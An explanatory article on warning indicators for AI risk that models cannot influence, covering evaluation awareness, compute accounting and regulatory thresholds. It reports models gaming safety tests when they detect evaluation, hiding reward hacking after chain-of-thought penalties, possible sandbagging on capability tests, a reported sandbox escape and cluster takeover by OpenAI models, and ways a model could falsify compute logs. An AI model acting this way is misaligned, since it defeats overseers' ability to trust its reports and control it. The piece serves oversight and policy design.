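# Warning indicators for AI risk that the AI system itself cannot influence

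## What the indicators are and why behaviour alone is not enough

A warning indicator for AI risk is a quantity that people monitor because a change in it should come before some harm from an AI system, early enough for somebody to act. The harm is usually misuse of a powerful system or loss of control, in which a system has left its authorised limits and its operators can no longer stop it or undo what it does. Most indicators in use are behavioural, meaning they are based on the system's own outputs, such as its score on a safety test or the number of suspicious passages in its transcripts. But a capable system can produce different outputs when its input looks like a test, so these indicators may not show how it behaves in actual use.

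External indicators measure the inputs to a system or the conditions around it. They include the amount of computation used to train it, the chips and electricity available to its developer, the number of people and organisations that use it, and the steps it is allowed to take without a human decision. None of these depends on the system's answers on a safety test.

Current practice relies heavily on behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which borrows its method from the warning work of intelligence agencies, lists seven indicators, all of them behavioural: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of a goal the developers did not intend, and drift in behaviour over time. The institute's definition of scheming includes keeping up an appearance of alignment, so more competent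 scheming would be harder to detect from behaviour. Company safety frameworks have a similar emphasis. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that many of them concentrate on what a model can do and tends to do, and give less systematic attention to its tools and the setting in which it runs.

### How a behavioural reading comes loose from the risk

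Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that an interaction is a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it in six models whose parameters anyone can download. They fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate test prompts from ordinary user conversations. At the best layer, it scored above 0.7 in every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also used another model to search the outputs for any sign of the same recognition, and it found none in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. Across prompts, the probe's scores hardly correlated with the signs found in the outputs. A transcript with no mention of a test is therefore poor evidence that the model did not register one.

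*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) replicates evaluation awareness on 37 open models and reports that the signals survive when researchers rewrite the prompts to control for format. This addresses the objection that the probe had only learned to tell school mathematics and quiz questions from casual chat. Evidence also suggests that recognising a test changes how models behave. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned a test also refused more requests and earned inflated safety scores. These studies show only a correlation, but the paper also cites an experiment in which researchers altered the internal representation directly, and the models' compliance with harmful requests changed.

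Training can produce awareness of being tested even when nobody intends it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) tracked the company's o3 model through a stage of training that rewarded success on tasks and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of responses whose reasoning identified the situation as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the model had not trained on such tests. On capability tests, that share stayed at zero.

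One of their alignment tests gives the model a reason to falsify a log of measurements. Between the late part of that stage and the released model, the rate of misconduct on this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and the share of samples containing reasoning about oversight and grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Safety training may have made the model behave well for good reasons, or it may have taught the model not to write such reasoning down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. Both explanations predict an excellent score, so the score alone cannot distinguish between them.

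Behavioural tests still catch a good deal of misbehaviour. On several of the OpenAI tests, the model misbehaved at a high rate even when its reasoning dwelt on oversight. But doubt about the results can prevent an assessment altogether. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge the alignment of one frontier model because the model remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

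Warning statistics from other fields offer limited help with AI. Ecologists and climate scientists look for critical slowing down, in which a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its measurements vary more and each one resembles the last more closely. Inferring a tipping point from these statistics assumes that the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. That is a safe assumption for a lake, but not for a model whose outputs depend on signs of testing. The method can also fail on systems that do not react to measurement. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, noted that some abrupt shifts occur without slowing down. Titus and Gelbaum (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, described shifts that show the opposite signs. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature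 does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a failure on collapsing honey bee colonies.

Google has published a case in which the drift between a behavioural indicator and the behaviour it was meant to reveal can be measured. Developers monitor a model's written reasoning, the step-by-step text it generates before an answer, for signs of trouble such as reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns a high grade without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

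The passage comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes it with some further detail. The run was small and was not part of any production model. Solutions with the marks of reward hacking became 26% more common during it. If that figure reflects the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, with about 46 at the end for every 11 at the start. Tracking the vocabulary alone would have shown a large improvement. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run doesn't show how large the effect would be elsewhere, but it does establish that the effect doesn't require the model to plan it, because training that penalises certain words tends to remove them.

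### Four families of external indicator

The best-developed family of indicators is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are easily confused with FLOP per second, a measure of chip speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip that performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Multiplying by the number of chips gives the total. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 5,000 such chips a little over ten weeks, and longer in practice because real runs fall short of a chip's full speed.

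Those operations fall into two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, it attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Inference compute, the operations needed to run the model after training, is a separate quantity.

Training compute can warn that a model with new and possibly dangerous capabilities is coming. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, and lower error tends to bring more capability. More capability tends to increase the potential harm from both misuse and failure, partly because people rely more on capable models. Because these are all tendencies, compute is an imprecise indicator. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model yet to test or to influence anything.

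A second family covers the other resources that raise capability, including a developer's stock of chips and power, the compute it uses for experiments and inference, improvements in training methods, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. These indicators warn of gains in capability that the compute count for a single training run leaves out. Heim and Koessler cite estimates from 2023 that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

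Deployment breadth covers how many people and organisations use a system, how many copies of it are running, and which sectors it is used in. It indicates how far a failure would spread and how hard the system would be to withdraw. It should include internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, which often starts before release. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing training compute with the number of users, so that regulators identify the most widely used models as well as the largest, though the number of users is unknown until a model is released.

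Delegated authority is what a system may do without a person deciding each step. It is a warning indicator because an error or a hostile act could take effect before anyone can refuse it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats both a system's permissions, such as running code, moving money or opening accounts, and the importance of whatever it is connected to as major influences on the risk of losing control. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), on AI agents that operate a computer directly, argues that once a model has real tools, sessions and permissions, much of the risk can come from how its operators configured them.

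These conditions are practical to watch. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends that policymakers work on deployment context, available tools and permissions because doing so largely avoids the unsettled questions about what models can do and what they are inclined to do. For example, a hospital can already list the actions open to its scheduling agent without a theory of machine deception. The list puts an upper limit on the damage the agent could do through its permitted actions, but it does not show how likely the agent is to do any.

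### Thresholds and errors

An indicator becomes an alarm when someone attaches a threshold to it, a level at which a rule or response applies. A compute threshold, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act, applies to training compute. Lead time is the interval between a reading and the danger it warns of. It varies considerably between families of indicators. Training compute can be known before a model exists, whereas an administrator can widen an agent's permissions in minutes.

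An indicator can give a false alarm, when its threshold is crossed but there is no danger, or it can miss a danger because the threshold isn't crossed. Lowering the threshold usually gives earlier warning and fewer misses, but more false alarms. Training compute thresholds produce both errors, since some very large models pose little concern and some small ones pose a lot. Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should act as a first filter to select the models that deserve scrutiny, and that tests of the models themselves should then inform the choice of safeguards. On that view, external indicators determine which models to examine and how early, while behavioural indicators are still used but relied on less.

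### Gaming by the system and gaming by its developer

Gaming an indicator means changing its reading without changing the risk it stands for. An AI system games a behavioural indicator when its outputs improve under test but the danger in use remains, whether or not the system has anything like intent. The Gemini run counts as gaming by the AI system, even though a developer's mistake triggered it, because the model's output changed. A developer games an indicator when it picks a flattering test, adopts a convenient definition or leaves part of a total uncounted.

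External indicators guard only against gaming by the AI system. The system's outputs cannot affect the reading, but a company that compiles the reading and has a commercial interest in it could still distort it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may game the thresholds and definitions in a classification scheme to reduce their regulatory burden. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, competition may also push firms that deploy AI to cut back on safeguards such as limited permissions when these are slow or costly to develop.

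An indicator that a developer cannot game has to rely on records that the developer does not control. Training compute meets this requirement fairly well. Heim and Koessler point out that companies that rent out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without revealing the customer's secrets. They add that a developer who trains with less compute to stay under a threshold will generally get a weaker model, so the risk falls along with the reading. This link weakens as better methods produce the same capability with less compute, which they expected to happen gradually.

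The two kinds of gaming can also overlap. If a developer has its own models write the software that schedules training jobs and logs their compute, the AI system could influence a measurement that is supposed to be external to it. Anyone who relies on the compute figure needs to know about this possibility.

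## Testing whether the AI system can influence an indicator

An analyst can test the claim that an AI system cannot influence an indicator, because it is a claim about cause and effect. A system influences a reading if the reading would have been different had the system's outputs been different. By this definition, a model influences the compute figure whether it falsifies the log or writes a faulty logging script.

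The analyst first has to define the indicator precisely. "The compute used for this model" could mean the number of operations the chips performed or the total in the developer's report, and these have different causes. The analyst also has to list the AI systems that the claim covers, because a model may have no access to a record that its predecessor maintains.

The analyst next traces the causes of the reading backwards. For reported training compute, an employee enters a total in a report, a script calculates that total from a log of chip-hours, and scheduling software writes the log while the chips run. Further back, engineers write the training code, and managers decide how large the run should be. At each step, the analyst asks whether an AI system does any of the work or advises the person who does.

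### Four routes from the system to the reading

An AI system may produce what an indicator measures, as it does with test scores. Some external indicators have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reports that this coding model adjusted the number of chips serving customers as traffic rose and fell. A power meter at such a site would partly measure the effects of the model's decisions.

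The AI system may also write or classify the records used for an indicator. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a rising success rate for the company's coding agent, Claude Code, based on a Claude model's judgments of which sessions succeeded. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing work and sort it into categories, partly with AI. A model that does the sorting can change the reported division of compute without changing how the compute is used.

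An AI model can also influence an indicator less visibly, through the developer's choices. If it invents a more efficient way to train its successor, the developer can get the same capability from a smaller training run. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic cautions that these figures do not translate into real training speed-ups, but they show that models can do this kind of work.

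Finally, the system may change users' choices. People who find an agent reliable may give it more permissions and check its work less often.

These routes damage an indicator in different ways. A falsified log makes the reading wrong, which a second record can expose. A more efficient training method leaves the reading accurate but makes the measured quantity a worse guide to the risk, so a second record would agree with the first. As people trust an agent more, they grant it more permissions, which correctly signals more risk, but they may also approve a larger share of its requests, which looks reassuring.

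The records can easily go wrong. Suppose a run uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of it in jobs that crashed and restarted under new names. If an AI-written script misses the restarted jobs, it reports a plausible total of 0.96 × 10^25, just below the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

A developer can also test a route of influence directly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes experiments in which a developer instructs a model to subvert research work inside a realistic copy of the company's systems, then counts how many attempts the company's oversight catches. A developer could test a compute log the same way, by telling a model to hide a training job and checking whether anyone notices. The paper lists as a limitation that such experiments don't show whether a model would try this unprompted. That matters less here, because the claim being tested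 is that the system *cannot* influence the reading.

### The argument from time order

A model, however capable, cannot alter the amount of compute used to train it, because the chips performed the training operations before the finished model existed. It can influence its test scores, because they depend on the answers it gives after training.

The argument applies to the compute itself but not to the record of it. Developers store logs and compile totals after a run, when the finished model may have access to both. They can reduce this problem by sealing the record as the run proceeds, for example by sending an outside party a daily hash of the log, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes audit trails that are difficult to falsify, possibly with cryptographic techniques, among its methods for verifying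 AI development. Sealing does not reveal whether an entry was wrong when it was recorded.

A usable version of the model also exists before training ends. OpenAI used early versions of GPT‑5.3‑Codex to debug the model's own training, and a fix that rescues a failing run can change the total compute used. In reinforcement learning, longer attempts at tasks also use more compute. But nothing a model does in the eighth week affects the first seven. A developer could therefore report separately how much compute it used before and after a version of the model first had access to the training systems.

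Earlier models are a bigger problem, because a model that helps with training can affect how much compute its successor uses and how the software counts it. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) puts the share of new code written by AI at 75% or more at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some of this work directly concerns training. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster, and in about two hours it found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix.

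The evidence on whether AI influences decisions, such as how large a training run should be, is more mixed than the evidence on whether it writes the code. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the output. Anthropic also tested its models' judgement at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a poor direction, and its best model as of April 2026 proposed a better next step 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, models did better only about 20% of the time. People still seem to make most large decisions, but often with AI advice. Chan and colleagues recommend surveying staff about AI's part in each high-stakes decision, including decisions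 about training runs, which would measure this influence more directly.

How much the earlier models matter depends on the danger. If the worry is that one model will conceal the scale of its own training, the argument from time order works well, provided the records are sound. Time order gives little protection against a harmful tendency that passes from each model to the next, because the analyst should then treat the whole line of models as one system.

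The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies should use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The newest model could not help train a successor during those months, and outsiders would have had time to examine the older models that did. The rule would delay a model's opportunity to sabotage research or shape its successor to its own ends. But auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research, and exceptions for safety work or monitoring could let companies game the rule.

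### Eight indicators and their remedies

The obvious remedy for a doubtful record is a second record kept by someone else, but this is not yet standard for reported compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the rules in the European Union and the United States and the voluntary arrangements in Britain all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. The table applies the procedure to eight indicators, and its last column gives the main weakness that remains after the remedy.

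| Indicator | Open route | Remedy | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past training compute | Early versions affect the rest of their own run; older models affect the developer's plans | Date the total and list the models with access to the run | Older models' advice is hard to trace |
| Reported training compute | AI writes the log or the script that adds it up | Cloud provider's billing records | Developer may own its chips or split a run among providers |
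| Chip deliveries | AI advice changes what the developer orders | Supplier's shipping records and customs data | Deliveries don't show how anyone uses the chips |
| Grid power | AI schedules the work that draws the power | Utility's own meter | Meter cannot separate training from other computing |
| Compute allocation logs | AI starts jobs and classifies them | Auditor reclassifies a random sample by hand | A job can serve two purposes |
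| User counts | AI attracts users, opens accounts or filters the count | Payment records and independent surveys | Free and shared accounts |
| Permissions granted | Users trust the system and widen its access; AI edits the settings | Access controls that no AI can change, checked against other services' logs | A system may gain access that nobody granted |
| Human approval rates | AI chooses what to submit and how to describe it | Planted requests that reviewers ought to refuse | Reviewers may learn to spot the plants |

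The compute, chip and power records are most useful together. A cloud bill gives the chip-hours, a shipping record gives an upper limit on how many chips could have been running, and a meter shows whether the site drew a plausible amount of power. Ansari considers cloud records, trade data and coarse power monitoring usable now. Counters inside the chips would be more direct, but current ones are a weak safeguard because their makers designed them for debugging and software can access them.

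Allocation logs are harder to check, since a developer can report the right total and still divide it wrongly. Dean and Larsen propose that each entry for a research job identify the agent that started it, so that an auditor can see which activity AI produced as well as which it recorded. Their public report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as not advancing capabilities, few enough for a person to read without relying on the AI that sorted them.

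For delegated authority, the list of permissions granted may differ from the access a system actually has. The Institute for Security and Technology's indicator for unauthorised resources includes acquiring elevated permissions. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox (a closed test environment) in July 2026 and took over one of the company's computing clusters. They also attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A list of the permissions OpenAI had granted would not have shown any of this.

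Hugging Face's own records revealed the break-in before OpenAI had publicly linked it to OpenAI's models, though the records could not identify the cause. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face shut the intruders out two days after the break-in and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI confirmed five days later that the intruders were its own models.

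Approval rates need a different check, because a second copy of the same approvals would add no information. If reviewers accept 99% of an agent's requests, the requests may be good or the reviewers may have stopped reading them. Planting 100 requests that reviewers should refuse would help distinguish these cases. If they accept 60 of them, the high approval rate is weak evidence that the agent's requests are good. Bodkin and colleagues propose a more demanding test, in which staff explain a piece of AI-assisted research to independent auditors without AI help, and work on it stops if they cannot. Their analysis of leading open-source AI projects found more code and fewer human review comments per line, which is consistent with approval becoming less careful.

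### Can any indicator be fully independent?

Every remedy in the table relies on people or software that AI may already influence. *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026) cites the company's own data, which also show rapid growth in use among staff who are not developers. So AI may help to write purchase orders and financial reports as well as training code. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote that staff increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". Outside auditors, utilities and cloud providers may use the same models, so on this view no indicator is fully outside the system's influence.

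Probably no indicator is completely independent of the AI system, but indicators can differ greatly in how easily the system can change them. A model can change its answer on a safety test immediately and without effort, and there may be no other evidence of what it would have done outside the test. Changing the number of chips delivered takes months and leaves orders, invoices and shipping records with several organisations. Hiding a training run from a power meter would mean changing the meter or finding another source of electricity. Ansari cites a figure of about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, an older and fairly small language model. That is equivalent to a steady load of 150 kilowatts, which the meter would record even if the job log omitted the run.

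A reasonable standard, which Ansari borrows from nuclear inspection, is therefore that interference should leave evidence, even if nobody can make it impossible. An indicator that a system can influence only slowly, with great effort or by leaving traces in independent records is better than one it can change freely. For example, a system would have to alter the job log, the cloud bill and the power meter readings consistently to mislead an auditor who compares them.

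This reply fails when the influence is legitimate and the records are accurate, as when a model finds a training method that needs less compute. The log, bill and meter will match but understate the danger. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, which would help to correct for this. But performance is measured by scores on capability tests, so the correction again relies on a behavioural indicator. A model that underperformed on those tests would make progress in training methods look slower than it was.

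The reply is also weak when a small discrepancy can hide a large danger. Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing could limit the error in a compute allocation report to about 6%, even under strong pressure to evade it. For a developer with the equivalent of a million A100 chips, 6% is 60,000 chips, which at full speed could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about six days.

Delay is a particular problem for indicators of authority. A compute report might appear every two weeks and a bill every month, which is far too slow to catch a change in an agent's permissions. A trace found after the harm can help an investigator, but it comes too late to serve as a warning. For permissions, the separate record has to update continuously and trigger a response automatically.

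Independent records also lose much of their value if the same AI model writes or interprets them all, because one fault could then affect all of them. People should make at least some of the comparisons from the original meter readings and invoices, without AI summaries. The Institute for Progress recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute, which would give governments a record that does not pass through the developer.

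## Counting training compute and closing the gaps in the count

A cloud bill or a power meter can confirm a developer's compute figure only if everyone agrees which operations the figure includes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the European Union's AI Act. They describe two ways to estimate training compute, from the model's design or from the hardware.

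### Two estimates of the same run

The design estimate needs the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and the number of tokens (the short pieces of text the model trains on).

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To process one token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A token counts again each time the model trains on it. One model in the Commission's examples trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its token count is about 10 trillion.

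The hardware estimate multiplies four quantities.

Training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the run actually achieves.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^11 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens. The design formula gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer has 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and reaches 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second. The run then takes 3 million seconds, or about 35 days.

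An auditor can use one estimate to check the other, taking the chips and days from a cloud provider's bill and the parameters and tokens from the developer's files. A large disagreement suggests that something is missing, but it can also have innocent causes. Outsiders rarely know the utilisation, and an auditor who assumed 30% in this example would get 1.8 × 10^25 from the same bill. Chips also run faster at lower numerical precision, often about twice as fast when each number takes half as many bits. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so the auditor has to use the peak speed for the precision the developer chose. Many developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again. This can increase the number of operations the chips perform by up to a third, but the Commission doesn't count the repeated operations.

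The design formula can overstate or understate training compute. It assumes that the model uses all its parameters on every token, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. If a model uses a tenth of its parameters on each token, entering its full parameter count would overstate the compute about tenfold.

The formula can undercount compute in reinforcement learning, where the model generates many attempts at a task and may be trained on only some of them. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter. If the model in the example generates 10^13 tokens of attempts and is trained on a tenth of them, generation uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training uses 1.2 × 10^24. A developer that applied the formula only to the tokens used for training would miss more than three-quarters of the total.

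A developer can make both estimates before a run, because it has to reserve the chips and choose the model's size in advance. During the run, it can check its logs for the chip-hours and tokens so far, and afterwards it can replace the planned figures with actual ones. Outsiders generally learn less, and later. They can count the parameters of a model they can download, but they depend on the developer for the number of tokens.

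A planned compute figure gives more lead time than a measured one. The run in the example passes 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold, about two weeks after it starts. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. A developer that waited until the model crossed the threshold could therefore notify in the fifth week, just before the run ended. The Commission avoids this by expecting developers to estimate the total before the main pretraining run and to notify it if the estimate meets the threshold. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep tracking the total for as long as the model exists, since later training adds to it.

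### Legal thresholds and their counting rules

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine non-compliant developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

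Three American states have a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets out its counting rule. New York adopted almost the same definition in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and its law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois alone among the three requires an independent audit every year.

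Most of the duties in these states depend on a developer's revenue as well as its training compute. In California, most requirements apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. New York and Illinois use the same revenue figure to define a large developer. A small company could therefore train a model using well over 10^26 operations and have few obligations.

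The counting rules differ most in how they treat work that supports a training run, such as generating synthetic data (training text written by AI models) and building reward models, which score a model's outputs during reinforcement learning. The table compares the Commission's guidelines with the definitions in the three state laws.

| Use of compute | European Union, 10^25 | California, New York and Illinois, 10^26 |
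|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including samples the developer discards | Not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher model for distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training reward models | Does not count | Not mentioned |
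| Safety tests and exploratory research | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Modifying another company's model | The modifier normally takes on duties above a third of the original compute | Material modifications count, with no stated minimum |
| Accuracy of the estimate | Within 30%, in the developer's best judgement | No method stated |

The Illinois entries follow a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before the governor signed it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same basic rule in the signed law, which counts compute used for the original training run and any material modifications.

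The 30% margin makes the European threshold less precise. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25. A regulator should therefore look closely at any figure above about 7.7 × 10^24, because the true total could exceed the threshold. The margin is reasonable for a forecast but generous for a finished run, when the developer has complete logs.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This power covers every gap described below, provided the Commission finds out about the model, but the decision then usually relies partly on behavioural tests, which the compute count does not need.

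The Commission can also change the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the state's Department of Technology may advise legislators to redefine who is covered.

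### Reusing earlier models

Developers can often reach a given capability with less counted compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated the savings from several such techniques and proposed a legal remedy for each. They covered the law as of the end of 2024, including an American executive order no longer in force, but most of the techniques still matter under the newer laws.

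One technique is model expansion, in which a developer adds parameters to a trained model and then continues training the larger model. Pistillo and Villalobos put the compute saving at 20% to 76%. The top figure comes from an image model. In the same experiments, the savings were 59.9% for a small GPT model and 39.2% for BERT, an early language model. A 60% saving would reduce the example run from 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to 9.6 × 10^24, just below the European threshold.

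The Commission does count the compute that went into the smaller model, but this closes little of the gap. In one experiment, the smaller model accounted for only 1% of the total compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower European threshold for expanded models, of 5 × 10^24 or, more cautiously, 2 × 10^24. These numbers need new evidence before they become law, because the models in the experiments were very small by current standards and the savings may not carry over to the largest ones.

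Distillation can save more. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can use up to ten times less compute, partly because some students are about ten times smaller than their teachers. That overstates the saving at equal capability, since a smaller student is often weaker. When they compare models at equal performance, the best distilled models used 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. The research group Epoch AI, in an analysis written with Google DeepMind staff, reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

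A rule could close this gap by covering any student whose teacher is above the threshold. New York briefly had such a rule. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the original law as covering models that developers produced by distilling a frontier model, including by training on its output. Legislators removed that clause in March 2026, in amendments that also brought the law closer to California's. Pistillo and Villalobos also propose a threshold ten times lower for distilled models, which would be 10^24 in the European Union. Regulators could apply it without knowing how large the teacher was, but it would also cover students of weak teachers.

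A developer could try to avoid regulation by training a teacher above the threshold, keeping it inside the company and selling only a student that falls below. This may not work in the European Union. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the AI Act may apply to models that a company never releases. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product it sells. It is less clear whether training a student counts as such work. The Illinois bill applies to anyone who trains a model above 10^26, so the teacher would bring the company under the law. But the developer could still sell the student without publishing the report required for each new frontier model.

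The count is even less informative when the teacher belongs to another company. Suppose a developer collects 100 billion tokens from a rival's model that uses 2 × 10^11 parameters per token. Generating that text took about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.4% of the European threshold, so counting all of it would hardly change the developer's total. Most of what the student gains comes from the teacher's training, and the rival may not disclose how much compute that training used. The student's developer could still disclose which models the student learned from and how many tokens it collected.

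A company can also build on a model whose parameters anyone can download. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the duties of a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. But the first company never crossed the threshold, and the second used only 31% of the original compute, so neither would normally have to notify the Commission.

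One fix is to give the duties to whoever takes the combined training compute over the threshold. Without a minimum contribution, this rule could apply to a hobbyist who made a minor change to a model just below the threshold. At the end of 2024, one website alone hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

Pistillo and Villalobos wanted American rules to count fine-tuning only when it exceeded 15% of the original compute, either in one round or over several. They derived the figure from published experiments on how a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. An improvement of about 2% is large enough to distinguish from random variation, and by their calculation it takes 14.4% more compute.

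That minimum now looks too high for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that had extra training in step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. Epoch's best guess is that o1 started from GPT-4o and that the extra training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Some of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer, but a 15% minimum would have excluded the extra training from the count. The state laws avoid this problem by counting all reinforcement learning, although a plain total still gives each of those operations the same weight as one in pretraining.

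### Compute outside the training run

A developer can train a smaller model and let it do more work on each request, for example by producing many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute per request can replace about 99% of the training compute. In mathematics and programming, 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more inference compute can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. By the general estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26 if each request used up to 1,000 times more compute.

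Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that cost limits the use of extra inference in a product with millions of users. Cost is a weaker limit on someone who needs only a few answers, such as a person trying to design a weapon. Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting the extra inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the total. That would be awkward in practice, because the same model would have a different total for each user, and the developer could not know those totals before release. A more workable rule would require developers to disclose the largest inference budget they offer and to test the model at that budget.

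Some of the compute that improves a model is used before or alongside its training. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pretraining, which Epoch considers an unusually high share. At that share, the example run would need another 6 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing its total to 3 × 10^25. A European developer would have to count the added compute if the data stayed private, but it is unclear whether the state definitions include it.

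The European exemption for public synthetic data creates a gap. The Commission exempts this data because a developer may not be able to tell it from other public text. But a developer knows which data it generated itself, and the wording seems to let it publish that data and leave the compute used to generate it out of its total. Limiting the exemption to data that other people generated would close this gap with little downside.

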